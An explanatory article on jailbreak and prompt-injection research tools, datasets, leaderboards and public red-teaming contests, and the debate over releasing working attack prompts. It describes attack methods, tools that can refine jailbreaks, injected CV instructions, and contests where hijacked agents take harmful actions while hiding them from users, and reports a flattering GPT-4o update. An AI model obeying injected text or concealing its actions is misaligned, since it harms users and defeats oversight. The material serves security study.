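# Public tools for exploring adversarial prompts, and the debate over releasing them

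## What adversarial prompts are and how they are tested

An adversarial prompt is an input written to make a language model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. People have shared such prompts since ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, at first on forums and later through websites, research datasets and software that anyone can download. Some of that software generates prompts, sends them to several models and records which prompts worked. Its makers intend it for developers looking for weaknesses in their own models, but it is equally available to people who want to exploit them. Researchers disagree about how much of this software to publish.

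### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A chat model learns from a very large body of text, some of it dangerous, and developers then train it further to refuse to share the dangerous parts. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to train the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that the ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. The training therefore gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. Many developers also add filters, which are separate programs that screen the incoming prompt and the outgoing answer.

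A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt, or a technique for making such prompts, that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes the success of hand-written jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. First, training pushes a model both to follow its user's instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a role-play prompt, which assigns the model a character without scruples, brings these aims into conflict. Second, a model can often decode a cipher or answer in a little-used language that its safety training barely covered, so it may answer a request in that form that it would refuse in plain form. Some jailbreaks work for only a single request, but a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them, which makes it far more useful to an attacker.

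Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though the software developer Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people use the term to mean jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will process for somebody else. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow the instruction. This can happen because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and has no built-in way to separate its user's instructions from the data it is processing. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

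So the person typing a jailbreak is the attacker, while in a prompt injection of this sort the person typing is often the victim. The terms overlap, however. NIST also uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user's own instructions compete with those of the company that built the application, and an attacker can hide a jailbreak inside an injected document. Most of what follows concerns jailbreaks.

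### The four parts of a test

A jailbreak test starts with a seed prompt, which is a plain harmful request, such as asking for help building a phishing website. The tester rewrites the seed using an attack type, which is a category of rewriting such as role-play or encoding, and sends the result to the model being tested, called the target model. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or a second language model, then decides whether the response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a response the judge considers harmful.

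Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in symbols in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A seed P becomes a rewritten prompt τ(P), the target L returns the response L(τ(P)), and the judge J compares that response with the original seed and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the simplest case, the attack success rate is the average of these outputs.

This invented example shows how a typical paper produces its table. A tester has 10 seed prompts, 3 attack types and 2 target models. Rewriting each seed with every attack type gives 30 prompts, and sending each prompt once to both models gives 60 attempts. The judge marks 16 of them as successful.

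| | Role-play | Encoding | Translation | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Model B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Both models | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

Which model looks weaker can depend on whether failures are counted by attempt or by request. Model B fails on more attempts, nine to Model A's seven. But suppose Model A's seven failures fall on seven different requests, while Model B's nine fall on only five. An attacker who can try all three attack types would then succeed on 7 of the 10 requests with Model A and 5 of the 10 with Model B, making Model A the weaker one by this count.

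Real tests are larger than the invented example. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test run by a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, used 264 seeds, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, with twelve attacks and eight models. It also sent every seed in its plain form, because a model that answers the plain request has not been jailbroken. The Resilience Gap is the difference between the results in these two conditions. Sending the plain seeds in the invented example would add 20 attempts, ten for each model.

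Success rates depend on how many responses are drawn for each seed and which ones are scored. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier paper that reported 89% success for its own method against 31% for an older one, both on a version of Meta's model Llama 2. The older method was tested with one response per seed, while the paper's own method was tested with 392, drawn under varying model settings, with only the most promising scored. With that many tries, even a prompt that works one time in a hundred succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent 160 plain seeds from another study 50 times each to a small Llama 2 model, with the randomness of its output set high, and got at least one response that counted as harmful for 83% of the seeds. That study had reported 31% from a single try,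 though with a different judge. A new jailbreak's success rate means little unless it is higher than the rate from repeating the plain seeds in this way.

Harmless seed requests can also inflate an "attack success rate", because a model's ordinary, helpful answers to them count as successful attacks. Those 160 supposedly harmful requests included questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work and how to use a dating app. Of the ten seeds on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model complied, seven that were borderline and two that clearly broke no rules.

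Errors by the judge can also distort comparisons between models. Let α be the true share of harmful responses. If a judge catches a share t of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, it will on average report a rate of tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two models that each give harmful responses half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from either. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The second model appears much less safe, but the entire difference comes from the judge's errors. Publishing a judge's overall accuracy, as many papers do, would not reveal this problem. Papers need to report the two kinds of error separately for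 each target model.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies, record every result with its model, attack, defence (any filter or other protection around the model), set of seeds and judge. They treat two results as directly comparable only when all five match, including their settings. This standard is demanding, but the examples above suggest that a looser one would not be enough, and that a claim that a jailbreak "works 90% of the time" means very little without these details.

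### Hosted and open-weight models

Where the target model runs also matters. A hosted model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can retrain it, change its filters, watch for misuse and close accounts. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) saw the effect of such changes when they tested public jailbreaks on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. About 71% of the prompts now succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised the success rate from 48% to 86%.

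Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot update the copies already in use. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. Outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

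Filters offer little protection for open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can switch them off. Users can also remove the model's own refusals by training it further, known as fine-tuning, and then they don't need a jailbreak. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already in circulation have had their safeguards disabled this way.

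According to NIST, researchers with full access to the parameters of open-weight models computed attack strings, some of which also worked on hosted models that they could reach only by sending prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to look for flaws in similar closed ones, since they can experiment there without a provider monitoring them.

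### From forum posts to tools

Hobbyists made the first public collections of jailbreaks. A Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gathered 12,800 members in six months, and others swapped prompts on the chat platform Discord. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted from December 2022 to December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and three prompt-sharing websites and in two existing datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. Most of these accounts posted only one jailbreak, but 28 kept posting improved versions for more than 100 days.

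One of the websites, JailbreakChat, held 79 jailbreaks and let visitors vote on how well each one worked against ChatGPT, a crude early version of the later leaderboards. It stopped updating after May 2023. By that autumn, jailbreak sharing had moved to general prompt-sharing sites such as FlowGPT, and from September websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks in the sample.

Much of this material, which once took an evening of scrolling through Discord to find, can now be downloaded. Shen and colleagues paired the jailbreaks with forbidden questions in 13 areas, tested six models, and released their code and an anonymised dataset for other researchers to use. Benchmarks then fixed the seeds and the scoring in advance, so that different teams could at least try to run the same test. By March 2025 NIST could list six public datasets for measuring how vulnerable models are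 to jailbreaks, including JailbreakBench and HarmBench, along with garak and PyRIT, two open-source tools that help developers look for weaknesses. Hong and colleagues have since merged 48 sources into a single database of 445,752 jailbreak entries, which they publish with a testing platform and a public leaderboard.

### Dual use

Material is dual-use when it serves both defence and attack. A developer can use a list of prompts that defeat a given model to repair it, and an attacker can use the same list to exploit it. Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They also warn that once test prompts are public, developers can train against those particular prompts, which raises scores without making the models more robust.

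There are three main positions on release. Supporters of open release would publish working prompts and the code that makes them for anyone to use, as JailbreakBench does and expects of those who submit attacks to it. Supporters of withholding would publish methods, categories of attack and overall results but keep the working prompts and code from the public, as MLCommons does. Supporters of controlled access would give working material to vetted people under conditions. The benchmark SORRY-Bench does roughly this by gating its dataset, and MLCommons also does it for authorised auditors and researchers.

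## How the tools generate, store and display prompts

A published jailbreak tool can contain working prompts, a program that generates new ones, or only a table of scores. The difference is easy to miss because one project often has a paper, a website, a dataset and a code repository, each with different contents.

### JailbreakLens

*JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual program for finding which part of a jailbreak prompt makes it work, which an attack success rate does not show. The team consulted four specialists in model security over eight months. The program divides a jailbreak into a question (the seed prompt) and a template (the reusable text around it). The team used an earlier research collection of prompts from the JailbreakChat website. The screen has five linked panels, or views.

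The user starts in the Configuration View by uploading questions and templates, choosing which to test and setting the number of repeats. The program puts every chosen question into every chosen template and sends the result to the target model, so 10 questions, 8 templates and 3 repeats produce 240 responses. GPT-4 then judges each response and assigns it to one of four classes. In a full refusal, the model gives no help. In a partial refusal, it declines the harmful request but follows harmless instructions in the prompt or offers ethical advice. In partial compliance, it supplies the forbidden content with a warning. In full compliance, it supplies the content and does everything else the prompt demands. A yes-or-no judge would have to count each partial response as either a refusal or compliance.

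The Summary View shows the outcome as a grid of questions and templates, with a pie chart of the four classes in each cell. If all the pies in a template's row look alike, the template matters more than the question. One specialist saw this pattern when he tested GPT-3.5. The other half of the view shows each template as a bar, divided into coloured segments for its components. Feng and colleagues distinguish eight types of component, such as the opening scene or the description of a character. The user can have the program delete a component, rephrase it or swap it for one of another type. The program then tests each variant and draws its pie chart. A large drop in success after a deletion suggests that the missing component was important, but the drop may also occur because the remaining text is incoherent.

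These results depend on GPT-4's judgments, so the Response View lets the user check them. It shows each response as a dot, coloured by class and placed near responses with a similar meaning. A blue dot (a refusal) in a red cluster (compliance) is worth opening because it may be mislabelled. The user can correct the label or write an extra rule for that question in ordinary language, which GPT-4 then uses to judge the responses again.

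The Keyword View goes down to single words. For each word k in a prompt p, the program computes an importance, which is high if the word is frequent in that prompt, rare in other prompts and close in meaning to the prompt as a whole. It then averages the results of all the prompts that contain the word, weighted by importance:

performance(k) = Σ importance(k, p) × performance(p) / Σ importance(k, p)

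Suppose a word has importance 3 in a prompt that gets full compliance 80% of the time, and importance 1 in a prompt that gets it 20% of the time. Its score for full compliance is (3 × 80 + 1 × 20) / 4 = 65%. The program calculates a score for each of the four classes and plots the word in a square with one class at each corner, nearest to the corners where it scores high. The plot can't distinguish a word split evenly between two opposite corners from one split evenly between the other two, because both appear in the centre. A high score also doesn't prove that the word has any effect, because the score is based on the results of whole prompts containing it.

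Users can test that in the Instance View, which shows the full text of one template, component by component. They can edit the template by hand or with the program's help and rerun it at once, so the program can be used to improve jailbreaks as well as analyse them. In the paper's only case study, one of the four specialists rewrote a weak template with wording that the Keyword View had picked out. More than half of the attacks with the new version succeeded, and he added the templates he had made to the collection.

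That case study covered only GPT-3.5. Feng and colleagues also tested GPT-4's labelling on 400 responses that the team and its specialists had labelled by hand. GPT-4 chose the right class for 80.25% of them, and for 90.25% once it had examples and extra rules for each question. In a second test, it gave the right component label to 80.26% of 841 sentences. Six outside experts then tried the system in sessions of about 90 minutes. They liked it, though one expert's corrections didn't improve the next round of judging. Experts also wanted to compare several models side by side, which Feng and colleagues left for future work. There was no comparison group, so the interviews don't show whether people find weaknesses faster with the system than with a spreadsheet.

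### JailbreakHunter

JailbreakLens needs a collection of known jailbreaks to start from, but people with a good jailbreak often keep it to themselves. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks for these private prompts in two public datasets of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million conversations) and WildChat (more than half a million). The program searches what users and models have already written and compares it with 666 jailbreaks that an earlier study gathered from social platforms, without sending anything to a target model.

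A million conversations are too many to read, so the user first narrows them down in the Filter Panel, for example to English conversations with one model in which a moderation filter flagged something. The Cluster View then plots the remaining conversations and the 666 known jailbreaks as points on a map, with similar content close together. A dense cluster away from the known jailbreaks may contain new ones. The map has tiles whose borders run from green to red as the success rate rises. The user can draw a box around a region to see its most frequent words and a list of its conversations.

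Each conversation opens in the Conversation View, which has a row for each turn. Each row shows whether the moderation filter flagged the user's message or the model's reply, and how closely the message resembles any known jailbreak. For a single message, the Comparison View lists the five most similar known jailbreaks and highlights the shared text.

The map is good for deciding where to read next, but its success rates don't measure how vulnerable a model is. Jin and colleagues count a conversation as a successful attack if OpenAI's moderation service, an automatic filter for categories such as sexual content, hate and violence, flagged any of the model's replies. A user who gets a violent story without any trick can count as a successful attacker, while a dangerous answer that the filter misses counts as a failed attack. The rates are also higher because Jin and colleagues started by choosing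 flagged conversations.

Jin and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, an expert filtered LMSYS-Chat-1M down to 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4 and noticed a region where 25 of 28 conversations counted as successes. Many of them opened with similar wording, unlike any of the 666 known jailbreaks in the reference collection, but a web search showed that an earlier paper had documented the prompt. In the second, another expert filtered WildChat for conversations in which the model refused at first and later produced flagged content. The filter returned 503 conversations. Some of the users had sent the same prompt again after a refusal, which a test that sends each prompt once would miss.

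Nine experts, two of whom had advised on its design, tried the system. All nine found jailbreak prompts with it, and eight agreed that doing so was easy. The system scored 68.7 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and two experts worried that newcomers would find it hard to learn.

### AdversaFlow

Developers can also train models on attack prompts. *AdversaFlow* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for watching an open-weight model learn to resist attacks. A "red" model rewrites seed prompts into attacks, the target model answers them, and a reward model scores the answers from −10 (very harmful) to 10 (harmless). The system then trains the red model on the attacks that worked, and the target on its good answers and on refusals to those attacks. The worst failures go back into the store of seeds. Each round uses 200 seeds and takes about an hour on the team's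 server with four data-centre GPUs. The team used versions of Llama 2 for both the red model and the target.

The interface has six views. The Control Panel starts and pauses training and sets how often the system draws seeds from each of five kinds of harm. The Embedding View maps the prompts by meaning. The Metric Monitor plots attack success next to the target model's score on a general reasoning test, because training a model to refuse can make it worse at ordinary tasks. The largest view, the Adversarial Flow, shows each round's answers as coloured bands, from refusals to full compliance. The user can zoom in to see which kinds of harm feed into which band. A second set of bands shows answers to the same fixed list of prompts in every round, so changes there come from the target model rather than the red model's new attacks. The Instance List holds the full text of prompts and answers.

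The remaining panel, the Fluctuation View, ranks prompts by how much the harmfulness of the target model's answers changes from round to round. Each answer has a harmfulness level l from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a prompt's fluctuation is the sum of the absolute changes between consecutive rounds, Σ |lₙ − lₙ₋₁|. A prompt with levels 5, 3, 1 and 0 over four rounds scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and the model seems to have learned to refuse it. A prompt with levels 0, 5, 0 and 0 also ends in a refusal, but it scores 10 because the model went from refusal to full compliance and back.

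Two security experts who had not helped design the system each worked through a case study. The first stopped after 20 rounds and saw that the system had concentrated on requests for help with malicious acts, while prompts about private information still got through. He changed the mix of seeds, continued, and picked the model from round 25, which had kept most of its reasoning ability. The second looked at prompts with high fluctuation, rewrote some of the model's answers by hand, and picked more seeds from the region of the map where the model was still failing.

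Deng and colleagues then tested the models on 384 prompts from another dataset. Attacks succeeded 87.2% of the time before training, 48.4% after 25 automatic rounds and 44.3% after 25 rounds with the first expert's adjustment. So most of the reduction came from the automatic training, and the visual interface accounts for at most about 15 fewer successful attacks. That difference does not show that the expert's diagnosis was right, because he had added seeds about private information and the test set contained only three prompts of that kind, two of which succeeded with or without his change.

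Deng and colleagues did not compare AdversaFlow with a rival system, partly because the makers of most of the best red models had kept them private for fear of harm. They also acknowledge that it can't analyse long role-play jailbreaks, which are among the most common in public collections.

### Archives, databases and leaderboards

JailbreakBench keeps an archive of adversarial prompts that research teams submit along with their attacks. Other teams can resend these prompts to check a reported success rate, or test a new filter on exactly the same text. Hong and colleagues count four target models, four attacks, five defences and six judges in the original JailbreakBench paper's experiments, which are small by current standards. JailbreakBench is also the only earlier project they credit with combining software, a dataset and a leaderboard.

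They overlooked at least one leaderboard, PandaGuard's. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a user combine interchangeable parts (19 attacks, 12 defences and several judges) with hosted or downloaded models. A plain-text configuration file names the parts and their settings, so another team can repeat a test by loading the same file. The software can run a full evaluation, generate attacks alone, or let people chat with a defended model. The team tested 49 models with it, using more than 3 billion tokens.

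Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* presents the results on a public website, with separate views for models, attacks and defences, and a fourth for overall statistics by type of jailbreak. A developer might use the models view to see how its model ranks and the defences view to choose a filter. The site gives separate results for four judges. One is a simple rule that looks for refusals, and the others are language models (GPT-4o, a Llama model and a Qwen model). The language-model judges give scores up to 10, and PandaGuard counts an attack as successful only at 10. In a sample output in the paper, the GPT-4o judge gives a response 10 and the Qwen judge gives it 3, so the same response would count as a success under GPT-4o and a failure under Qwen.

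PandaGuard's leaderboard shows scores and rankings but no prompt text. The project's public repositories contain its attack code, configurations and results.

By contrast, JAILBREAKDB, the merged database from Hong and colleagues, contains many prompts but almost no information about how they performed. It has 445,752 jailbreak entries and, for comparison, 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14 sources. Each row has five columns.

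| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| system_prompt | The standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation |
| user_prompt | The user's message |
| jailbreak | 1 for a jailbreak attempt, 0 for a benign prompt |
| source | The dataset, collection or attack method behind the row |
| tactic | 1 if the prompt uses a technique such as role-play or encoding, 0 if it is a plain harmful request |

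The 445,752 entries include both seed prompts and jailbreaks. A row with 1 under "jailbreak" and 0 under "tactic" is a seed prompt, meaning a plain harmful request. Anyone who wants only the jailbreaks has to filter for rows with 1 in both columns. The table has no column for a target model, a response or a date, so it can't show whether a prompt ever worked, which model it worked on or whether it still does.

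Hong and colleagues publish their test results as a separate dataset. It includes 166,200 records from attacks, covering 100 harmful requests for each of 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence. Each record contains the model's full response, even when it is harmful, along with the judges' decisions, the settings and the number of queries. The tests used different prompts from those in JAILBREAKDB, so the results can't be used to tell which of its entries work.

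### Test runners

A test runner sends attacks to a target that the user chooses and records the responses. The two best known are garak and PyRIT. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) describes garak as a scanner that relies heavily on fixed sets of attacks, which makes it easy to run but hard to adapt. *Jailbreaker* (Gupta, 2026) lists PyRIT's parts: targets, converters that transform a prompt, attacks, scorers, a memory, ready-made scenarios, a scanner and a graphical interface. Users who can program can combine these parts in ways PyRIT's makers never planned. *AVISE* criticizes PyRIT for requiring a lot of skill in writing prompts and producing no formal report, while *Jailbreaker* argues that it leaves users too much to assemble. Both papers promote their own tools, so their criticisms are better evidence of what those tools were meant to do than of PyRIT's quality.

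The security company SpecterOps released Gupta's tool, Jailbreaker, on 29 June 2026. He wrote it because manual testing had left him with prompts, screenshots and notes scattered across browser tabs. He gives the example of a company that wants to check a customer-support chatbot before launch.

The tester first saves a profile for the chatbot, including its settings and access key, and selects it as the target. Some attack types need a second model, the attacker, which reads the target's refusals and tries again, and a third model can serve as the judge. The tester then types in a seed prompt and sends it in plain form as a baseline, like the plain seeds in the MLCommons benchmark.

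Next, the tester picks a single attack type, a family of attacks such as role-play, or everything in the built-in registry. Jailbreaker generates the prompts, sends them, and stores the seed, the final prompt, the model's settings, the response and the judge's score in one record. For multi-round attacks, it stores each round.

After finding one suspicious response, the tester can check how often this happens by uploading a list of seeds, labelling them by category and running every seed with every chosen attack type. With 10 seeds and 20 attack types, the software tracks 200 runs and can repeat any that crashed. It shows the results as a heatmap, a grid whose colours show where the failures cluster, and the tester can click through to the individual records. The tester can export everything as a spreadsheet file, tighten the chatbot's instructions and run the same 200 tests again.

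The software lets one model play several roles, so a target can judge its own answers. This is convenient for experimenting but a poor basis for a report, because a model that fails to recognise a request as harmful may well misjudge the answer too. Gupta provides only the worked example for Jailbreaker, with no user study or accuracy figures.

AVISE, from the University of Oulu, runs in similar steps. It loads the configuration, carries out the attacks, evaluates the responses and writes a report. The first test built with it has 25 scripted conversations in which the attacker invents an innocent reason for asking. Scripts like these tend to stop working when the target says something unexpected, so a small language model can rewrite each later message to fit the target's last reply. A second copy of the same model acts as the judge. The report contains the settings, every rewritten message,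 the full conversations, the judge's decisions with reasons, and a summary, written by a language model, that suggests fixes. It also gives a margin of error, which is wide with only 25 cases. If a model fails 10 of them, its failure rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 59%.

The stored conversations were essential for checking the judge's verdicts. Lempinen and colleagues ran the test on nine models and then read all the logs themselves. With the rewriting model switched on, the judge was right in 92% of cases. With it switched off, the judge reported 60 successful attacks, but only 16 of them were real, and it missed three others. Someone who saw only the summary would have thought the plain scripts succeeded about three times as often as they did.

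### Design choices that matter for release

The table compares the tools by where their prompts come from, which models they test and what a user can see. PandaGuard appears twice because its website and its software differ so much.

| Tool | Source of prompts | Target model | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakLens | The user's collection, plus edited versions | GPT-3.5 in the published study | Full prompts and responses |
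| JailbreakHunter | Logs of real conversations | None | Full conversations |
| AdversaFlow | A red model, working from stored seeds | An open-weight model of the user's choice | Full prompts and responses |
| JailbreakBench | Submissions from researchers | A fixed set | Full prompts and a leaderboard |
| PandaGuard website | None on display | Models already tested | Scores and rankings |
| PandaGuard software | Generated by 19 attacks | The user's choice | Full responses and scores |
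| JAILBREAKDB | 48 earlier sources | None | Full prompts, no responses |
| AVISE | Stored scripts, rewritten during the test | The user's choice | Full conversations and a summary |
| Jailbreaker | Generated from the user's seeds | The user's choice | Full records, heatmaps and exports |

Stored prompts are easy to copy, but developers can also easily block them once they have seen them, as happened to many ChatGPT jailbreaks in November 2023. A program that generates prompts stays useful longer because it can write new wording for every seed and, with an attacker model, adjust to each refusal. A project that publishes its generator but not the prompts it produced has therefore not withheld much. Some tools combine stored and generated prompts. JailbreakLens starts with a stored collection and ends with new templates, and AVISE starts with fixed scripts that a model then rewrites.

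The tools differ in which models a user can target. Visitors to a leaderboard can only see results for models that its makers have already tested. PandaGuard's software and Jailbreaker work with any model that the user can connect to. Companies need this to test their own chatbots, which public benchmarks won't cover, but users can also target somebody else's chatbot. Gupta doesn't describe any requirement for users to show that they have permission to test the target.

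Summaries are safer to publish than full text but less reliable, because readers who get only a success rate have to trust the judge behind it. Lempinen and colleagues could correct their judge because they had the conversations, and JailbreakLens has a view for finding mislabelled responses. Full records can be useful without being public. An AI developer could run JailbreakHunter on its own servers, where the logs already are, and show the conversations only to its safety staff. Jin and colleagues point out that even this raises a privacy problem, and that users and developers would need to agree on when anyone may read such conversations.

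Access rules are separate from how a tool generates, stores or displays prompts, since the same file can be offered through an open link or a form. Anyone can download Jailbreaker and run it on their own computer with the attack types it comes with, although SpecterOps intends to review new ones before sharing them. Datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face can have a gate, where users must fill in some details before they get access. The gate for *JailbreakQR*, a dataset of fewer than a thousand items for work on jailbreak judges, has fields for an institutional email address and an ORCID, the identification number that many researchers use. People who lack either can write "PLACEHOLDER" instead, so anyone can get access unless somebody checks the entries by hand.

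## Public games and contests that collect prompts

Security companies and researchers also collect adversarial prompts by inviting the public to write them. Players attack a model on a website, which tells them whether each attempt worked and rewards them with points or money. The organiser records what they type. In the best-known games of 2023, players tried to extract a password or a set phrase from a model. In newer contests, they try to hijack AI agents, which are models that can act for a user by sending emails, editing files or making purchases.

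### Passwords and set phrases

The security company Lakera has run its game Gandalf since May 2023. The game puts a password in a language model's standing instructions, and the player has to get the model to reveal it. The player then types the password into a separate box, so the game needs no judge to decide whether the attack worked. A correct password opens the next level, which has stronger defences. More than a million players had sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses by the time Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues published *Gandalf the Red* (2025).

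For five weeks in late 2024, Lakera ran a randomised version to compare defences, and 15,448 players wrote 279,675 prompts for it. The site gave each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot restricted to certain topics. The last level combined a word filter, a check by a second model call and a long warning in the instructions. Of the players who reached it, 2.9% beat it on the general chatbot, 6.3% on the summariser and 6.4% on the restricted chatbot. Players got through fewer levels on average with the summariser and the restricted chatbot, so those who reached the last level there may have been better players, and the general chatbot's lower rate may not mean it was safer.

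In Tensor Trust, a simulated bank game from the University of California, Berkeley, players write both the attacks and the defences (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). Each player protects an account with a secret access code and two pieces of text, which the site places before and after a visitor's input. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, should say "access granted" only to a visitor who enters the code. Attackers see neither the code nor the defence. An attacker who gets the model to say those words steals part of the balance, and a failed attack earns the defender a little play money. The site accepts a defence only if the right code works, so nobody can win by making the model refuse everyone. Players submitted 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences.

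HackAPrompt, a contest also held in 2023, offered $37,500 in prizes and drew more than 2,800 people. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges. In each, a model had an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence, and players had to make it output a set phrase or a hidden key instead. Players solved nine of the challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

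Players in the contest could first test prompts in a playground, where 7.7% of 560,161 attempts succeeded. They then submitted their best prompts for scoring, and 83.2% of those 41,596 succeeded, because the players had already discarded most of their failures.

### What players do for points

HackAPrompt gave more points for short prompts and for attacks on ChatGPT. In the paper's worked example, a 500-token prompt that beats a challenge of difficulty 3 on ChatGPT scores 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points. The same prompt would score half as much on either of the other models. Schulhoff and colleagues had expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target, since it was the playground's default and had fewer defences than ChatGPT, but it received only 10% of the playground prompts. ChatGPT received 49%, and Google's Flan-T5, which had its own $2,000 prize, received 41%. Prompts also became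 shorter near the deadline, probably because players were trimming them for points. Attackers outside the contest don't have this reason to keep prompts short, so a filter trained on these prompts might work poorly on long ones.

Tensor Trust's organisers had to change the rules soon after launch because players at the top of the leaderboard kept reusing the same attacks on weak accounts. The new rules required anyone attacking a lower-ranked account to obey a restriction, such as writing without vowels. Some of the stranger prompts in the dataset therefore result from the rules and reveal little about the model. Players also copied attacks that had been used against them, and successful tricks spread within weeks. How often an attack type appears in the data depends on this copying as well as on how well the attack works.

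A computer can check for a set phrase such as "access granted" without error, and no one is harmed if the model says it. But developers don't train models to refuse to say it, so the games test whether a model sticks to its instructions, not whether it refuses dangerous requests. Toyer and colleagues tested whether the attacks carry over by adapting three promising ones to ask three commercial chatbots, in ten wordings, for a joke about Kim Jong Un that the chatbots normally refused to tell. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. More serious requests took further work by hand. The games are therefore a good source of ideas for jailbreaks, but an attack's success rate in a password game is a poor estimate of its success rate on harmful requests. Pfister and colleagues also accept that password extraction is too narrow a task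 to support general conclusions.

### Contests on AI agents

Lakera's newer game, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, has players attack ten simulated AI applications. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in which 947 users wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded. The site scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and a player needed more than 75 to move up a level. It also assigned each player one of seven models at random for the whole game, so players could not choose the weakest one. A single leaderboard ranked all players, regardless of which model they had.

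The largest cash contests take place on the Arena, a website that the security company Gray Swan opened in September 2024. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that players in the first contest, on chatbots, could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. In March 2025, AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sponsored a month-long contest on agents. Players attacked 22 models, whose names were hidden, across 44 scenarios. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, which were awarded for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model. Automated judges ruled on each entry, and players could appeal to human experts.

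*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. The paper's average success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it is calculated per user session rather than per attempt. Hidden prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

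Gray Swan's next big contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, focused on attacks hidden in material that an agent reads while working. Each scenario starts with an unfinished conversation in which an agent is doing a routine job. The player controls one piece of text that the agent will read, such as an email or a comment in a file, and has to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final reply to the user. In most scenarios, a program checks the action and a language model judges the reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

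Players succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of attempts, with rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include trial runs that players never submitted for judging. Counting only submissions raises the overall rate to 13%. The players had an advantage over most real attackers because they could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action the agent had to take.

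The contest has become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened IPI Black, its largest contest so far, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. IPI Black has new scenarios every week until 2 November and targets agents running in the same software that companies use for their products.

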